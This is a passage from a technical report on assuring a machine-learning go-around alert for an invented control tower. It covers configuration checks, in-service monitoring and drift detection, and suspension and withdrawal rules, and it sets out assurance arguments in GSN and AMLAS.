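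The team also had to write the standards it was checking against, because none existed for this type of system. The revision history in the FAA's *Standards and Guidelines to Define and Adapt Values for MSAW* (1998) begins on 17 November 1997 and shows two revisions within the first month. The current equivalent is the FAA's *Standards and Guidelines (S&G) to Define and Adapt Values for MSAW/CA Variables* (2021), available only on the agency's network. Eurocontrol's guidelines for the same kind of warning cover its full life cycle and include technical guidance on optimising it.

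The go-around tool's configuration is small enough for software to check. At the invented airport, a separate program hashes every file once an hour and compares the results with the approved list. It also reads the threshold from the running software, because the value in use can differ from the one in the file. People who can edit the settings cannot edit the approved list. If the model, threshold or input processing does not match, the display shows "not available" and the supervisor receives a message.

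Software can also block a bad version of the model before it reaches the tower. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls for machine-learning systems in service. It describes release software that rejects any model that misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. But the review found that many studies only propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic operation. A provider should therefore test the release software itself, for example by submitting a model with a deliberately wrong hash.

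A configuration can match the approved one and still be unsafe. Guam's software contained the inhibition that the regional office had approved, so an hourly comparison would not have flagged it. The provider also needs to test what the tool does. Every night, the invented tower's software replays one recorded arrival that must produce an alert, one that must not, and one for which the display must show "not available". At Guam, a simulated aircraft descending towards the hill would have revealed the problem on the first day.

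Such a test also has to check the values themselves. In August 1997, the FAA announced that all but two of its 192 altitude warning functions were working properly. The following month, its review found three facilities where staff had entered heights above the ground into a system that required heights above sea level. At two of them, the alert heights were hundreds of feet too low. A test aircraft flying close to the ground would still have triggered an alert, so test cases should lie just above and just below the intended limit.

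Some of the configuration is outside the software. After a fatal crash in Maryland in 1996, an NTSB investigator visited the radar room that had handled the flight. The only loudspeaker for altitude warnings was covered with heavy paper, apparently held on with masking tape. The FAA later required supervisors to check the speakers as part of the shift checklist. Supervisors in the invented tower check the sound on its alert display in the same way.

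### Approving changes in advance

A provider that retrains its model every year could spend much of each year on re-approval. It may therefore ask its authority to approve a range of changes in advance. The provider and the authority would agree on the permitted changes, the tests that each must pass and the limits on the results. The provider could then release any permitted change whose results fell within those limits without waiting for a new decision.

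This arrangement suits routine retraining because the inputs, scope and tower procedures stay the same. The provider has to set the pass marks before it sees any results, which makes a poor result harder to excuse. Faster approval can also improve safety if traffic has changed and the old model's predictions are getting worse. Staff are less likely to bypass a procedure that takes days instead of months.

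Advance approval requires more evidence at the start, because the safety case has to hold for the whole range of permitted thresholds. Suppose the agreement allows any threshold that produces between 50 and 80 alerts a year on the fixed data set. At 80 alerts, about 0.6 a year would appear during a take-off roll, instead of 0.5. The safety objective would then allow one wrong decision in 60, and the provider would need 178 error-free simulator trials instead of 149.

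Small changes can also add up. If each new model is allowed to predict five fewer go-arounds than the one before, four releases could reduce the number predicted from 60 to 40, and recall from 20 to 13 per cent. The provider can prevent this by comparing every version with the original baseline.

The shortage of data is harder to overcome. With 300 go-arounds, a model whose true recall is only 15 per cent has roughly an even chance of passing a test that requires 15 per cent. A supplier allowed to submit one version after another will probably get a weak one through by luck. The agreement should therefore limit the number of attempts and require a record of failed ones.

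The limits must also be specific. Before the Guam accident, an FAA order already allowed facilities to inhibit altitude warnings temporarily if the alerts interfered with operational priorities, and called for a brief written report. This order was close to an advance approval, but "temporarily" is too vague for a computer or an auditor to check.

The invented airport asks for advance approval of two kinds of change. One is retraining with the same inputs and scope, if the new model and its threshold produce between 50 and 80 alerts a year. The other is a data feed update that adds no delay and leaves the alerts unchanged when the old and new feeds run side by side. The request excludes larger threshold changes and any extension of an inhibited area, because these could change how controllers work, which cannot be measured by replaying old arrivals.

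## Monitoring the tool in service

Conditions at the airport will change even if nobody changes the tool, as airlines bring in new aircraft types, winds vary from year to year, and controllers get used to the alerts. Regulation 2017/373 therefore requires the safety assessment to specify monitoring criteria that the provider uses to show the service still meets its safety criteria. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, but notes that domains other than airworthiness still need specific guidance. Until that guidance exists, a tower has to set and justify its own limits.

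### Measures, limits and responses

The invented airport runs its tool at the high-precision setting, which should produce about 67 alerts a year, 60 of them correct. Its monitoring plan is as follows:

| Measure | Reviewed | Limit | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed health | At every update | Data older than the scope statement allows | Display shows "not available"; supervisor calls a technician |
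| Arrivals marked "not available" | Monthly | More than 150 | Engineers look for the cause |
| Input drift | Monthly | A shift that changes the number of alerts by 10 per cent in a replay | Engineers trace the source |
| Alert rate | Monthly | No alerts, or 13 or more | Engineers check feeds and settings within a day |
| Precision | After each alert | A running score of 12 (explained below) | Safety specialist reviews the false alerts |
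| Recall | Quarterly | 7 or fewer predicted out of about 75 go-arounds | Safety specialist reviews the missed go-arounds |
| Lead time | After each alert | Arrival closer than 3.6 nautical miles when the alert appears | Engineers measure the delays |
| Human response time | After each alert with a departure waiting | More than 23 seconds | Tower manager reviews workload and display |
| Acceptance and override | Every six months | More than 3 of about 11 alerts rejected or unanswered | Safety specialist interviews controllers |
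| Response to go-arounds without an alert | After each one | Any late response | Safety specialist investigates |

The limits for lead time and response time come from the 33-second budget for holding a departure. Old data and display delay may use up 10 of those seconds, which leaves the controller 23.

Ordinary computer monitoring would miss most of these problems. As Nirujan and colleagues point out, a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal. They also found that existing systems rarely connect warning signals to the people accountable for responding. The plan above therefore names an accountable person for every limit.

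Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which suit the tower well. Supervisors provide real-time oversight and can switch the tool off. Engineers and the safety specialist provide systemic oversight by looking for trends over weeks or months. A compliance manager checks that the reviews took place and that nobody relaxed a limit after it was exceeded.

The human measures need the most careful interpretation. In their guidelines from the SafeOPS project, Beller and colleagues recommend measuring response times, errors, workload, acceptance and trust, among other things. A high acceptance rate could mean that controllers find the alerts useful or have stopped questioning them. A low rate could mean that the model has got worse or that its alerts come too late to hold the departure. The 20 controllers together make only about 22 decisions a year, so the figures are useful only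 for deciding what to ask in interviews.

### What 67 alerts a year can show

A year of alerts in service can only narrow precision to between about 80 and 96 per cent, the same range as the shadow trial. A single month gives a much wider range. Suppose the tower receives six alerts in a month and starts a review if three or fewer are correct. If precision is still 90 per cent, the tower will start an unnecessary review in about 1.6 per cent of months. If precision has fallen to 70 per cent, it will start a review in only about 26 per cent of months.

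A stricter rule would not help much. Starting a review when four or fewer are correct would catch the fall in 58 per cent of months, but it would also raise a false alarm in 11 per cent, or more than once a year.

**Pooling.** The provider can collect alerts over a longer period before judging them:

| Period | Review if this many or fewer are correct | False trigger at 90% precision | Catches a fall to 70% |
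|---|---|---|---|
| Month (6 alerts) | 3 | 1.6% | 26% |
| Quarter (17 alerts) | 12 | 2.2% | 61% |
| Year (67 alerts) | 54 | 1.4% | 98% |

The yearly rule is reliable but slow. If precision falls in July, half of that calendar year's alerts predate the change, so the yearly result reflects only part of the fall.

The supplier could also pool results from several airports. Four similar airports would together produce as many alerts in three months as one airport produces in a year. Pooling works for detecting faults in shared software, but it would hide a problem with one airport's wind sensor.

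**Sequential tests.** A sequential test updates the evidence after every alert instead of waiting for the end of a period. One common type is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), and the invented airport uses a simple version. Each false alert adds 4 points to a running score and each correct alert subtracts 1, but the score never drops below zero. A review starts when the score reaches 12, for example after three false alerts in a row.

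The points reflect how strongly each result suggests that precision has fallen from 90 to 70 per cent. After such a fall, an alert is three times as likely to be false (30 per cent against 10) but only slightly less likely to be correct (70 per cent against 90). The natural logarithms of these two ratios are about 1.10 and −0.25, so a false alert should count a little over four times as much as a correct one.

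On average, this test would give a false trigger about once every 350 alerts, or roughly every five years, much like the monthly rule. These are the average numbers of alerts each would need to detect a fall:

| Precision falls to | Monthly rule | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 alerts | 46 alerts |
| 70% | 23 alerts | 19 alerts |

The running score is better, but it still takes more than three months to detect the larger fall and about eight months to detect the smaller one.

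The delay is tolerable because a fall in precision is not very dangerous at this airport. At 70 per cent precision, about 20 of the 67 alerts would be false. About seven of these would appear while a departure was waiting, so the tower would hold seven departures a year unnecessarily, instead of two. A fall in precision is still worth investigating, because the same fault could be making the tool miss go-arounds, and false alerts could make controllers distrust correct ones.

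Recall is harder to monitor. At a recall of 20 per cent, the tool should predict about 15 go-arounds in a quarter that has 75. The plan's trigger is seven or fewer predicted. This gives a false trigger in about 1 per cent of such quarters, but if recall halves to 10 per cent, the trigger detects the change in only about half of them.

A leading indicator can reveal a problem before there are enough errors to count. The model scores every arrival, about 8,300 a month, and most scores never become alerts. Suppose that 2 per cent of arrivals, about 167 a month, scored above 0.1 during the shadow trial. Chance alone would rarely take the monthly count outside the range 128 to 206. If a faulty feed raised the count by a third, engineers would probably notice within a month. They would know that the scores had changed, but not whether the alerts had become less accurate.

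The tower needs similar indicators for harm. According to a conference working paper published by ICAO (2024), the UN's civil aviation organisation, losses of separation have become very rare, and current measures miss other encounters with a significant collision risk. Late responses to missed go-arounds are similarly rare at the invented airport. But engineers can measure the closest distance between the aircraft in all of the 80 or so cases a year in which a departure has just taken off. If the typical distance shrinks, controllers may be reacting more slowly.

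### Detecting drift

Drift detection looks for lasting changes rather than single errors. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that run on live data, distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. At the airport, a radar software update could cause sudden drift, and an airline's slow replacement of its fleet could cause gradual drift. Winter winds recur every year, so engineers should compare January with previous Januaries rather than with the preceding autumn.

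The simplest method compares recent inputs with the training data. Engineers divide each input, such as headwind, into bands and check whether the share of arrivals in each band has changed. They need no record of which aircraft went around, so the result is available at once.

Large samples make harmless changes look important. If headwinds vary with a standard deviation of 8 knots, a simple statistical test on 8,300 arrivals would flag a change of only 0.3 knots in the average. The test also assumes that arrivals are independent, although aircraft landing in the same hour meet similar winds. The invented airport therefore bases its limit on how a change affects the alerts. Engineers apply the observed shift to the fixed set of recorded arrivals and count how many alerts appear or disappear.

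Comparing inputs cannot reveal a new airline rule on unstable approaches, because the rule changes only the outcomes. Methods that track errors can detect the change, but the review warns that errors may increase only after it has happened. At an airport with 75 go-arounds a quarter, detection could come six months late, whereas the airline could report the new rule much sooner by phone.

The provider also has to choose which kind of failure to look for. In a study of a model that predicts hospital readmissions, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare three criteria:

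- **Average performance stays above a limit.** This is easy to understand, but it can hide a decline in one group of cases.
- **Performance stays above a limit in each chosen group.** This is more sensitive, but each group needs enough data, and testing many groups raises the risk of false triggers.
- **Predicted probabilities are not too extreme for any group.** This is the most sensitive criterion, but it may react to a very small group or to a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

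For the tower, it is only practical to set formal limits on average precision and recall, because seven false alerts a year are too few to divide by runway direction and weather. The safety specialist can still read all seven cases and look for anything they have in common.

Another approach is to run an idle model alongside the live one. At the invented airport, the idle model could be a version retrained on recent data, and engineers would count the arrivals on which the two disagree. Growing disagreement would suggest that newer data lead to different predictions. The idle model must not replace the live one automatically. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that its proposed framework initially prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems, so a retrained version would still have to go through the change procedure.

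### What published monitoring has found

Little evidence from aviation has been published. Sridhar and colleagues monitored their experimental system for identifying vehicles from the air and found that it drifted because it encountered vehicles or conditions that were not represented in its data. This finding supports monitoring, but they do not report how quickly performance declined.

AeroSense, an air traffic forecasting tool that has entered operational use, predicts traffic volume over the next 15 minutes and updates its forecast every minute. According to *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026), it accurately followed quiet periods and sudden increases in an online evaluation. But the evaluation lasted one day, which contains 1,440 one-minute updates but only 96 non-overlapping 15-minute periods. One day also cannot show how well the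 tool forecasts when the season or the airlines' schedules change.

SafeOPS's development plan included monitoring and maintenance after deployment, but this stage was outside the project's scope. More evidence may come from cockpit systems. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that, according to EASA's AI programme manager, EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service.

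Medicine has a longer record of monitoring such tools. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied a CUSUM test to a tool that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from a group of medical centres. The test raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was left fixed, but a model that the researchers kept retraining adapted and stayed well calibrated. This is good evidence that sequential tests can detect real drift, but a single airport has far fewer go-arounds to learn from than a group of medical centres has patients.

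Eurocontrol's *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert* (2010), a study of a conventional alert, analysed safety occurrences as sequences of alerts and of actions by pilots and controllers. A tower's log for a machine-learning tool should allow the same analysis, because an accurate alert provides no protection if nobody acts on it in time.

### When a successful mitigation makes a correct alert look false

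All these measures depend on knowing which alerts were correct. As with the FAA's SMART platform, a correct alert looks false if staff prevent the predicted event. Suppose a tool raises 100 alerts about overloaded airspace, 80 of them correct. Staff reroute flights after every alert and prevent 60 of the 80 overloads. Only 20 alerts are then followed by an overload, so measured precision is 20 per cent instead of 80. If the tool also missed 40 overloads, measured recall is 33 per cent (20 out of 60) instead of 67 per cent (80 out of 120).

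Feng and colleagues describe the same problem in hospitals. If doctors give extra care to patients whom the model considers high-risk, fewer of those patients return, and the model's measured precision is too low. A monitoring test may then raise false alarms or miss a real decline.

The go-around tool mostly avoids this problem, because holding a departure does not make an unstable approach stable. The exception is a go-around caused by a departure that is slow to leave the runway. If the controller holds that departure, the runway stays clear and the arriving aircraft lands. Suppose this happens after 5 of the 20 correct alerts that come each year while a departure is waiting. The tower would then record 55 correct alerts and 12 false ones, and precision would appear to be 82 per cent instead of 90. The yearly rule would trigger in about four years out of ten, although the model had not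 changed.

Retraining on these records would make the tool worse. The developers would label the five approaches as normal landings, and the new model would learn to give similar approaches lower scores. The tower would receive fewer alerts, controllers would release more departures, and the go-arounds would return.

A false alert can also look correct in the record if a controller responds to it by ordering a go-around. A model retrained on that record learns to raise more alerts like it. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) cites earlier research showing that careless updating can degrade a model whose predictions affect outcomes. In some of that research, heavy reliance on the predictions led to more false positives after retraining.

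Testing a new model in shadow operation does not solve the problem while the old one is live, because controllers are still acting on the old model's alerts. The main remedies differ in how many usable cases they would give the invented airport:

| Remedy | Cases a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record the action, and measure precision only on alerts that nobody acted on | About 45 | Excludes the busiest traffic |
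| Ask experts to review held departures | About 20 | Experts must judge what would have happened |
| Hide all alerts for one month in six | About 11 | Controllers lose the warnings |
| Hide a random half of the alerts that come with a departure waiting | About 11 | Controllers lose warnings without knowing when |

Recording the controller's action is the easiest remedy, and the others depend on it. The log should include the controller's response, the position of the departing aircraft, and the outcome. At this airport, about 45 alerts a year come when no departure is waiting, so a hold cannot have affected the result. If 40 of them are correct, the interval for precision runs from 76 to 96 per cent. The tool should log these alerts even if the provider stops showing them to controllers.

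Leaving the held cases out of retraining is safer than labelling them as normal landings, but it removes examples of busy traffic, where alerts matter most. The developers should therefore keep training on recordings from before the tool entered service.

Two expert reviewers, a controller and a pilot, could look at each held departure without knowing whether the tool had issued an alert. They would judge whether the arriving aircraft would have landed if the departure had gone ahead, and they could answer "unclear". If they judge 55 alerts correct, 7 false and 5 unclear, precision lies between 82 and 90 per cent. Reporting this range is better than forcing the reviewers to guess.

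**Hidden periods.** Hiding the alerts for a time gives much cleaner evidence, because nobody can act on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that change outcomes, describes a similar method that keeps some people outside a model's influence, and warns of serious ethical concerns when the stakes are high. If the tower hides the alerts for one month in six, it would need about six years to collect 67 hidden alerts. During the hidden months, the display must show "not available".

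**Random hiding.** Gower-Winter and Krempl go further and propose assigning predictions at random, before a model enters service, to find out whether they change outcomes. No tower could accept random go-around alerts, but it could adapt the method by hiding a random half of the real ones. Their formula estimates the minimum number of cases in each group:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

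Here *a* and *b* are the shares of cases followed by the event in the two groups, and 3.841 is the critical value for a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. Without a hold, about 91 per cent (20 out of 22) of the alerts that come with a departure waiting would be followed by a go-around, compared with about 68 per cent (15 out of 22) with a hold. The formula gives about 24 alerts per group, and collecting both groups would take more than two years. With that many alerts, the test has only about an even chance of finding the effect, and raising the chance to 80 per cent would take roughly twice as many.

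The 2026 review also describes a method for determining whether a model caused the drift in its own data. The method requires deliberately misclassifying some incoming cases, which would also be unacceptable in a control tower.

The invented airport therefore records the action after every alert and has experts review the held departures. A provider with a congestion tool has a harder choice because staff may reroute traffic in response to nearly every alert. The provider could compare each forecast with a simulation of the traffic without the rerouting, but its precision figure would then depend on the simulation as well as the tool.

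### Reporting incidents and passing on faults

Some failures are too serious to wait for statistics before responding. In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 covers the reporting, analysis and follow-up of occurrences in civil aviation. The European Commission's *The European Aviation Safety Programme* (2022) presents the regulation as part of a move towards a more proactive, evidence-based approach to safety.

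An ordinary report about two aircraft coming too close may not mention the alerting tool, especially if no alert appeared. The invented airport therefore adds the tool's version, its status and the controller's display to every report about a go-around. Staff also report these events, even if nobody was in danger:

- A controller tries to stop a departure during its take-off roll because of an alert.
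- A controller clears an aircraft to cross the runway because an alert predicts a go-around.
- The tool stops for more than a minute without anyone noticing.
- A controller responds late to a go-around that had no alert.

Every night, software searches the logs for the events that controllers are supposed to report, because people cannot report a failure they did not notice. The safety specialist compares the results with the controllers' reports. If the software regularly finds unreported events, the provider should ask whether the controllers missed them or were afraid to report them.

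Reports from other airports can reveal faults that a single airport would rarely see. The model is specific to the invented airport, but other customers may use the same display, input processing or monitoring software. A fault that causes an unnoticed stoppage once every 10 years at one airport would do so about twice a year across 20 airports. The supplier may be the only organisation that receives all the reports.

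Airworthiness law already covers this. As EASA's concept paper explains, the EU's Part 21 rules for aircraft design include collecting and investigating data, reporting potentially unsafe conditions, and deciding what corrective action is needed and by when. The process can end in an airworthiness directive, which makes the correction mandatory. EASA's *NPA 2025-102* (2025) proposes guidance to align the airworthiness rules, including Part 21, more closely with Regulation 376/2014.

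A supplier's legal duties for a tower tool depend partly on how the equipment is certified or declared. The provider should put its own requirements in the contract rather than rely on a duty written for aircraft. At the invented airport, the supplier must report within two working days any fault that could cause a missing, late or misleading alert, including faults found at other customers' sites. The supplier's notice must include the affected versions and a suggested temporary precaution, even if the cause is not yet known. The airport has the same duty to report faults it discovers to the supplier.

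### When to suspend or withdraw the tool

The provider needs to agree on withdrawal criteria before the tool enters service, while nobody is attached to it. The invented airport distinguishes suspension, which is quick and temporary, from withdrawal, which ends the tool's approval.

The supervisor suspends the tool immediately if it stops without anyone noticing, or if an alert leads to a runway crossing or an attempt to stop a rolling departure. The supervisor also suspends it if the alert rate exceeds its limits and engineers cannot explain why within a day. Controllers then follow the fallback procedure.

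At this airport, a two-week suspension would lose the tower only about two correct alerts, and probably no more than one of them would come while a departure was waiting. It therefore makes sense to suspend the tool on suspicion and investigate afterwards. Suspension is harder to justify for a safety net such as short-term conflict alert. IFATCA (2025) warns that deactivating safety-net alerts removes a layer of protection and makes controllers more vulnerable. The same objection would apply to the go-around tool if controllers came to depend on it, or if managers increased traffic because of it.

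Withdrawal requires stronger evidence. The provider withdraws the tool if any of these conditions applies:

- No more than 54 of 67 alerts are correct after expert review, and nobody can correct the cause.
- The tool predicts fewer than 15 per cent of go-arounds over a period with at least 300 of them.
- The same fault leads to a second suspension within 12 months.
- Controllers respond late to three go-arounds without an alert in one year, and the investigation links the delays to reliance on the tool.

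The last condition includes an investigation because three late responses could occur by chance. If 0.8 late responses are expected a year, three or more would occur in about one year in 20. Even if reliance on the tool tripled that rate, the tower would have three or more in only 43 per cent of years. The safety specialist therefore investigates every late response, including the first.

After a suspension, the tool returns to service only when engineers have found the cause, replayed the relevant arrivals and confirmed the approved configuration. If they cannot find the cause, the tool stays off even if it appears to be working again. After a withdrawal, the provider has to reopen the assurance case and run a new shadow trial before controllers see another alert.

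## Putting the argument together and reviewing it

By now the provider has a scope statement, safety objectives, test results, simulator recordings, an approved baseline and a monitoring plan. A regulator who receives these as separate documents cannot easily see how they are connected, for example how a shadow trial relates to the risk of two aircraft climbing out close together. The assurance case has to set out these connections clearly enough for an outsider to find the weak ones.

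### The argument in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way of drawing an assurance case as a diagram. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a claim is called a goal, and that a strategy describes how the case's author breaks a goal into smaller ones. The author continues until each goal is small enough to support directly with evidence, which GSN calls a solution. The author attaches context, assumptions and justifications to the goals and strategies they apply to, and can mark a goal as undeveloped, meaning it still needs support.

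The full case for the go-around tool would fill several diagrams. Its upper levels, written as an indented list, could look like this:

- **Goal 1.** Within the declared scope, an arriving and a departing aircraft are no more likely to come dangerously close with the alert in use than without it.
  - *Context:* the scope statement, the safety objectives and the configuration baseline
  - *Strategy:* argue separately about scope, targets, model, controllers, changes and monitoring
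  - *Justification:* a failure in any one of these could add risk even if the others were sound
  - **Goal 2 (scope).** The tool raises alerts only in permitted conditions, and controllers can work safely without it in all others.
    - *Evidence:* tests of the input checks; counts of training examples for selected combinations of conditions; simulator sessions in which the tool fails during a busy period
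    - *Assumption:* the tower handles no more traffic than it did before the tool arrived
  - **Goal 3 (targets).** If the tool and the controllers meet the safety objectives, Goal 1 is true.
    - *Evidence:* the analysis of missed, false, late, misleading and lost alerts, with comments from controllers and pilots
    - *Assumption:* without the tool, controllers respond late about once a year to a go-around with a departure just airborne
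  - **Goal 4 (model).** The installed model predicts at least 15 per cent of go-arounds and raises fewer than 15 false alerts a year.
    - *Evidence:* the test on a separate year of recordings; the replay through the installed software; the 12-month shadow trial
    - *Assumption:* future approaches resemble those of the trial year
  - **Goal 5 (human authorisation).** A controller decides on every hold, and controllers respond safely whether or not an alert appears.
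    - **Goal 5.1.** The software cannot carry out a mitigation.
      - *Evidence:* an inspection showing that the alert computer connects only to the display and the log
    - **Goal 5.2.** Controllers do not try to stop a departure that is already rolling because of an alert.
      - *Evidence:* 149 simulator trials without a wrong decision
    - **Goal 5.3 (undeveloped).** Controllers keep watching arrivals that have no alert.
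      - *Planned evidence:* 59 hidden simulator trials after months of use
    - *Assumption:* controllers behave in the tower as they do in the simulator
  - **Goal 6 (change control).** The tool in service is the version that the evidence describes.
    - *Evidence:* approval records; the hourly check of files and threshold; the nightly replay of three recorded arrivals
    - *Assumption:* suppliers announce every change to the data that the tool receives
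  - **Goal 7 (monitoring).** If another goal stops being true, the provider finds out and suspends the tool in time.
    - *Evidence:* the monitoring plan; calculations of how soon each limit would detect a decline; practice suspensions
    - *Assumption:* the logs reveal every late response, including those that nobody reports

The evidence for Goal 5.3 cannot exist when the tool enters service, because the trials are meaningful only after controllers have worked with the alerts for months. The provider could ask its authority for an approval that expires after six months unless the trials have taken place. At 67 alerts a year shared among 20 controllers, each controller would see fewer than two alerts in that time, which is hardly enough to form a habit. The first six months would therefore be fairly safe, but good trial results at the end of them would prove little, so the provider would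 have to repeat the trials after a year or two.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Goal 4 needs the most specialised argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, supplies patterns for it, which are GSN arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. It applies mainly to models that developers train on labelled examples before service, as the go-around model is. Paterson and colleagues explain the six stages using a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs:

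1. **Scoping.** Safety engineers decide what the component must achieve for the whole system to be safe, without mentioning machine learning. The car's detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Requirements.** Developers translate these into measures for a model, covering at least performance and robustness. The example combines all three requirements into one score, called mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The model must maintain it in specified amounts of rain, fog and glare, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden.
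3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, accurate, complete and balanced between types of sign. Developers prepare one set for development, one for internal tests and one for verification. In the example, they remove German road signs because the car will drive in the UK, and add synthetic images because too few real ones show heavy rain.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices in a log, and run the internal tests. From the models that pass, they choose one by weighing missed signs against false ones.
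5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers use the third data set, which deliberately contains many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Mathematical proofs can add evidence for small changes to an image.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the real hardware, software and sensors match what the developers assumed, repeat the tests on that hardware, and set up monitoring.

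At the end of each stage, the team fills in the blanks in the matching pattern. If the results are poor, the team may return to an earlier stage.

The second stage of any AMLAS case deserves a close look because a combined score can hide the error that matters most. A detector could reach 0.90 while missing signs in more than 5 per cent of frames. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that the score guarantees that all three original requirements are met, but this may be harder than testing the requirements separately. The go-around tool has separate limits for recall and false alerts, which avoids this difficulty.

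AMLAS assumes somebody else has identified the right safety requirements. It leaves hazard analysis, system-level testing and the overall safety assessment to the system-level case, for which Paterson and colleagues recommend companion guidance called SACE. For the tower, AMLAS would produce most of the argument for Goal 4 and parts of Goals 2, 6 and 7. It would contribute very little to Goals 3 and 5, so a supplier with a complete AMLAS case would still have no evidence that controllers keep watching the runway.

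The system-level work also continues after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe an AMLAS project for a tool that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Once the tool was in use, hazards appeared that the designers had not foreseen, such as a correct cancer finding with an incompletely marked tissue map. The team had to return to its hazard analysis.

### Overarching Properties and the NLR framework

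Instead of following the stages of development, an assurance case can start from the properties that a finished product must have. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report for the FAA, do this with three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what the users and other stakeholders want.
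- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. Innocuity is the difficult one for a neural network, because engineers cannot identify which parts of the network no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues therefore have engineers list every way the component could contribute to a hazard. For each one, a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output must reduce the risk. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such a list complete.

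The researchers tried the approach on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre line of the runway after touchdown. "DAL A" in the title is the strictest assurance level, which applies because a failure could be catastrophic. Three cameras feed three neural networks, which each estimate the aircraft's sideways position and heading. They used an existing network, trained on 179,327 flight simulator images of one type of small aircraft on one runway. Its error on night images was four to six times as large as its error in other conditions.

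A network cannot detect its own errors, so the flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This protection depends on the networks making different mistakes. If they were trained on the same data, low sun could skew all three estimates in the same direction, and their agreement would look like a correct result.

Paul and colleagues provide arguments and sample requirements, but not the evidence that a real approval would need. Their open questions include how to assign a failure probability to a model and how to test whether a data set represents complex conditions. The question behind innocuity is still useful in the tower. The model scores every arrival, but the controller needs only the alerts, so the provider hides the scores from supervisors.

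Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, look at the whole operation and go well beyond safety. Their framework, developed largely at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), rates a design in up to ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. The assessors work through seven steps:

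1. Set the objectives, scope and criteria.
2. Describe the operation, including people and procedures.
3. List everything that can vary, from sensor errors to reaction times.
4. Build scenarios in which those variations cause serious problems.
5. Assess each area using the scenarios.
6. Weigh the results together.
7. Improve the assessment wherever the results are too uncertain.

The assessors rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, or give it more than one of these ratings if they cannot tell which applies. The designers then revise the system, and the cycle starts again.

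The trial concerned the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante, a Spanish airport with one runway. A machine-learning model predicts when each aircraft will land, and conventional optimisation software proposes an order for landings and take-offs. The developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of simulator exercises. If ISA proposes a new order and the controller does nothing, the display stops flashing after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen. The controller still has to clear each aircraft by voice, but in one of the assessors' scenarios, a distracted controller misses the change, follows the new order too late, and clears a departure when an arrival is already close to the runway.

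Stroeve and colleagues rated ISA in seven areas. At the final design stage, they considered safety, resilience, human factors and accountability at least tolerable. Responsibility and liability could still be unacceptable, partly because a controller might be liable after following bad advice. The evidence varied greatly in depth. The simulations took eight people about 90 days and included eight sessions with tower controllers, whereas the assessment of accountability and responsibility used an interview with one company director. The assessors recommended further simulations in which ISA is made to give wrong advice, to see whether controllers notice. ISA did not advance to tests in an operational environment.

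| Approach | What it requires | What it was tried on | What the go-around tool would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | An argument for the model in six stages | A stop-sign example; medical, car and wildfire systems | Safety objectives, and evidence about controllers |
| Overarching Properties | Evidence of intent, correctness and innocuity | A hypothetical runway alignment system | Evidence for each premise, and a case for the controllers' part |
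| NLR framework | Ratings in up to ten areas, repeated as the design matures | A prototype sequencing tool | Detailed assurance of the model, and numerical limits |

The NLR framework and AMLAS fit together well. *HUCAN*, a paper by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues about the project that produced the NLR framework, confirms that the framework has no methods for learning assurance. A provider could use AMLAS for the model and the NLR steps for the tower around it.

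### Published cases

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for a digital twin of the UK airspace that aircraft fly through between airports. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system that uses data from that system to predict its behaviour. The air navigation service provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built this one to train and test AI agents that control simulated traffic.

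The top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Eleven smaller claims support it, grouped under four strategies:

- **Data:** the radar, weather and flight data are relevant, complete and correct.
- **Virtual environment:** the twin represents and replays these data properly, and generates realistic practice scenarios.
- **Trajectory prediction:** simulated aircraft fly like real ones, with a similar amount of variation.
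- **AI agents:** the connection to the agents is reliable, and people can assess the agents' performance and plans.

Each strategy relies on the one before it, so an error in the radar data could undermine all four.

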